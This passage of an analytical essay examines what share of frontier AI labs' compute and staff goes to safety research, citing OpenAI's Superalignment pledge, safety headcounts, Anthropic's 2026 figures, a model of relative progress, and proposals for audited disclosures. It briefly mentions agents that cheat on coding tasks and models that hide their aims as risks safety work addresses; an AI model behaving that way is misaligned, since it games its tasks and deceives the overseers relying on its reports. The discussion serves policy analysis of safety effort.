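The best-known promise of compute for safety dates from 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. Because this amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink if OpenAI secured more compute.

Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, 20% of the 2023 total would be 5% of the company's compute after one year, 1.5% after two and 0.1% after four, and would average about 0.6% over the four years. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* therefore thought that 3% of a lab's compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised. On these figures, 3% would be about five times the four-year average.

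OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources, according to Fortune (2024), which cites earlier reporting by its journalist Jeremy Kahn. Both of the team's leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after it was formed. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) had left by August 2024.

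This is only one case, and the reports don't give the share the team actually received. But the company made a specific, public promise to a team it had called vital, so its failure to keep that promise supports Cotra's worry. This also happened before AI systems did much of the research, when giving up compute should have set the lab back less against its competitors.

### Counts of safety staff

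Headcounts give a rough idea of how labs divide human labour. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reports that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%. The labs declined to provide headcounts, so Olson turned to the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

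Glass.ai's count probably misses some safety staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called it too low, though none gave a different figure. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 safety staff, replied that safety work is spread across its main teams.

The count is generous in other ways, since it includes temporary fellows, participants in bug bounty schemes (which pay outsiders for finding faults) and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many of these people do not work on preventing a catastrophe. But the 11,000 employees include many who do no research, so safety's share of researchers could be well above 3.4%.

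None of this is much evidence about how AI labour will be divided. If safety and capabilities researchers each direct the same number of AI copies, safety's share of AI labour will match its share of researchers. But a lab could just as easily give one group ten times as many copies per researcher.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic published more direct evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the lab's research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the compute goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI.

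The 12% is closer to a share of AI labour, although compute spent on AI-driven research may include experiments as well as running the AI researchers. It corresponds to a labour ratio of 0.14, since safety gets 12 units for every 88 elsewhere, and the 6% corresponds to a ratio of 0.06. The tenth in the main example falls between the two, so it is realistic for at least one lab in at least one week.

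The two percentages also imply that AI-driven research used at most half of the compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety got only 4% of the remaining three quarters. The shares probably differ because the largest experiments and training runs serve capabilities, which would fit the view that safety research needs less compute.

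Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If their work was divided in the same way as the compute for AI-driven research, roughly 3,600 of them were working on safety. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that a safety group with thousands of agents already exists.

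Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they cover a single week, which may not be typical. It plans to publish the figures regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

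Anthropic may also give safety more than other labs do. One participant in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* exempted Anthropic from the scenario, arguing that many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. The figures also don't yet test Cotra's prediction, which was about what labs would do once AI was rapidly accelerating research. In August, Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision.

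### Whether any lab has committed to a share

In October 2025, Cotra and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that no lab had committed to spending a particular fraction of its resources on safety. This still seemed true a year later. Anthropic had disclosed how it spent its compute in one week, but that does not oblige it to spend the same share next year.

In November 2026, ptd was still asking labs to promise 25% of their compute to safety, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, and ptd puts the strongest public model at 169. The 25% comes from an analogy with nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. ptd considers this share far too low but chose it as a politically possible first step. One person's blog post is weak evidence that no lab has made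 such a commitment, but a lab that had made one would have good reason to advertise it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds in its model that a lab does only slightly worse by fixing a constant share for safety early than by waiting to learn how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In the same model, giving safety research extra compute taken from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results depend on assumptions about how safety knowledge reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

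### What the shares are worth

The next table shows how fast a safety group with each share would progress, relative to the capabilities effort, when both fields are at the same level and equally productive. It treats each share as the ratio of safety labour to capabilities labour, which changes the results by at most slightly more than two percentage points. The last column shows how far the safety group would eventually lag behind a group as large as the capabilities effort if everyone's labour doubled every six months.

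| Basis | Share | Rate at λ = 0.4 | Rate at λ = 0.5 | Delay with growing labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI-driven research | 12% | 43% | 35% | 18 months |
| Anthropic, all research compute | 6% | 32% | 24% | 24 months |
| Glass.ai's staff count | 3.4% | 26% | 18% | 29 months |
| Shlegeris | 3% | 25% | 17% | 30 months |
| Ten researchers in 1,000 | 1% | 16% | 10% | 40 months |
| Rohin | 0.3% | 10% | 5% | 50 months |
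| Cotra | 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 60 months |

Diminishing returns to labour reduce the disadvantage of having a small share, but don't eliminate it. At λ = 0.5, Cotra's 100 researchers make 32 times as much progress as they would if progress were proportional to labour, but their rate is still only 3% of the capabilities effort's. If a group as large as the capabilities effort could develop some safety method in six months, Cotra's group would need about 16 years at λ = 0.5 or 8 years at λ = 0.4, with constant labour. A group with 3% of the labour would need about three years at λ = 0.5 or two years at λ = 0.4.

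Growth in AI labour shortens these times a great deal, but a group with only 0.1% of the labour still ends up ten doublings, or five years, behind, whatever the value of λ.

The rates for shares of compute are probably too high, because a group with 3% of the compute can run fewer experiments as well as fewer AI researchers. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 for both inputs together, 3% of the compute gives a rate of 12%, and 0.3% gives 3%.

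Applying one value of λ to groups that differ a thousandfold in size is also risky. Crowding may be much worse among 100,000 copies than among 100, in which case the small group does better than the table implies. But the small group does worse if 100 copies are too few to cover the necessary problems.

### What counts as safety work

All these shares depend on which work counts as safety. Cotra raised this problem when her interviewer suggested that the law might require labs to spend most of their compute on safety. She said auditors would have to ask each team leader what they were working on, and she doubted that regulators had the technical depth to judge the answers.

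Much safety work also improves the product. A model that resists jailbreaks is safer and easier to sell, and an agent that doesn't cheat on coding tasks is more trustworthy and more useful. This overlap helps a small safety group inside a reluctant lab, because the group can justify more compute for work the lab wants anyway. It also makes the share of resources the lab says it spends on safety less informative, since the lab might have done the same work without a safety group.

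When compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, and therefore called its 6% figure conservative. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, however much it also helps safety. They want to verify that a lab has slowed down, so they need to prevent it from hiding capabilities research under another name. The rule would undercount a lab's safety effort, perhaps badly. They concede that the boundary between safety and capabilities work is hard to define and that many cases are borderline.

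For example, suppose a lab has 100 units of research labour. Six go to work that helps only safety, 84 to work that helps only capabilities, and ten to mixed work that helps both equally (the ten is invented). The lab can report a safety share of 6% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the mixed work as safety. In the research equation, the mixed work counts towards both, so safety has 16 units and capabilities 94. At λ = 0.5, safety then advances at 41% of the rate of capabilities, compared with 25% if the mixed work did nothing for safety.

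The true figure depends on how much the mixed work helps prevent a catastrophe. If a unit of mixed work is worth a fifth of a unit of dedicated safety work, the rate is 29%. Work that a lab chooses for its commercial value may well be worth that little, because customers rarely pay for protection against a model that hides its aims.

The definition matters even more when a lab commits to a share. This lab could promise to spend 15% of its research labour on safety and already be keeping the promise if mixed work counted. Without the mixed work, it would have to move nine units to safety, which would more than double the dedicated work.

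The size of a share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 21% for customers and 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. The 4% for other research is 6% of the lab's research compute. Shlegeris's 3% is also a share of the whole company's compute, and would be 4.4% of research compute in a lab with this split. Counting the classifiers as safety would double safety's share of total compute from 4% to 8% without adding any research.

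Dean and Larsen want labs to publish a breakdown like this, perhaps every two weeks, and to have an outside auditor check it. Each report would describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the lab had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge the classification. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even if the lab tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could tell whether a lab had cut capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but they could not reliably distinguish a safety group with 3% of the compute from one with 0.3%.
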